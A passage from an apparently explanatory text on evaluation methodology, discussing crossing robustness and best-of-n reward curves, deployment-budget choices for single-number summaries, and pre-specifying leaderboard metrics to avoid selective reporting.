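Scionis and colleagues give a real example of one curve lying above another. Under the ℓ∞ norm, their top classifier by area is more robust at every perturbation size than a classifier trained against three norms at once, so any reasonable summary would rank it higher. It scores 66.7% at the reference limit and has 87.7% of the best possible area, while the other classifier scores 36.0% and has 45.6%.

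Whether one curve stays above the other depends on the range of budgets. A's curve lies above B's at every n from 2 to 146, so a developer who never draws more than 100 responses would choose A whether they compared end scores, peak heights or areas. With measured curves, an evaluator can be confident that the curves don't cross only if the simultaneous interval for their difference stays on one side of zero throughout the range.

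A known deployment budget is a good reason to report one number even when the curves cross. If a developer always uses best-of-16 on similar prompts with the same policy, true reward at n = 16 is what matters. A scores 0.89 there and B scores 0.72, so B's advantage at n = 1,024 is irrelevant, and averaging it in would make the number less useful. That number is no longer enough if the developer later raises n or trains a policy against the same reward model.

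Leaderboards use one number because readers want a ranking, and two curves that cross don't provide one. But readers use different budgets, so no single budget is right for all of them. A leaderboard can still sort models by one number if it states the range, axis and weights used to calculate it, and publishes the curves so that readers can recalculate it with their own choices.

Royston and Parmar recommend a similar practice for clinical trials: researchers should state the time limit for the main result and can then explore others. They also warn that no single summary can adequately describe a treatment effect that changes direction over time. Choosing the main summary before the test is especially important when curves cross, because otherwise the developers of X and Y could each pick two of the four rows in the attack table and truthfully report that their own model was more robust.
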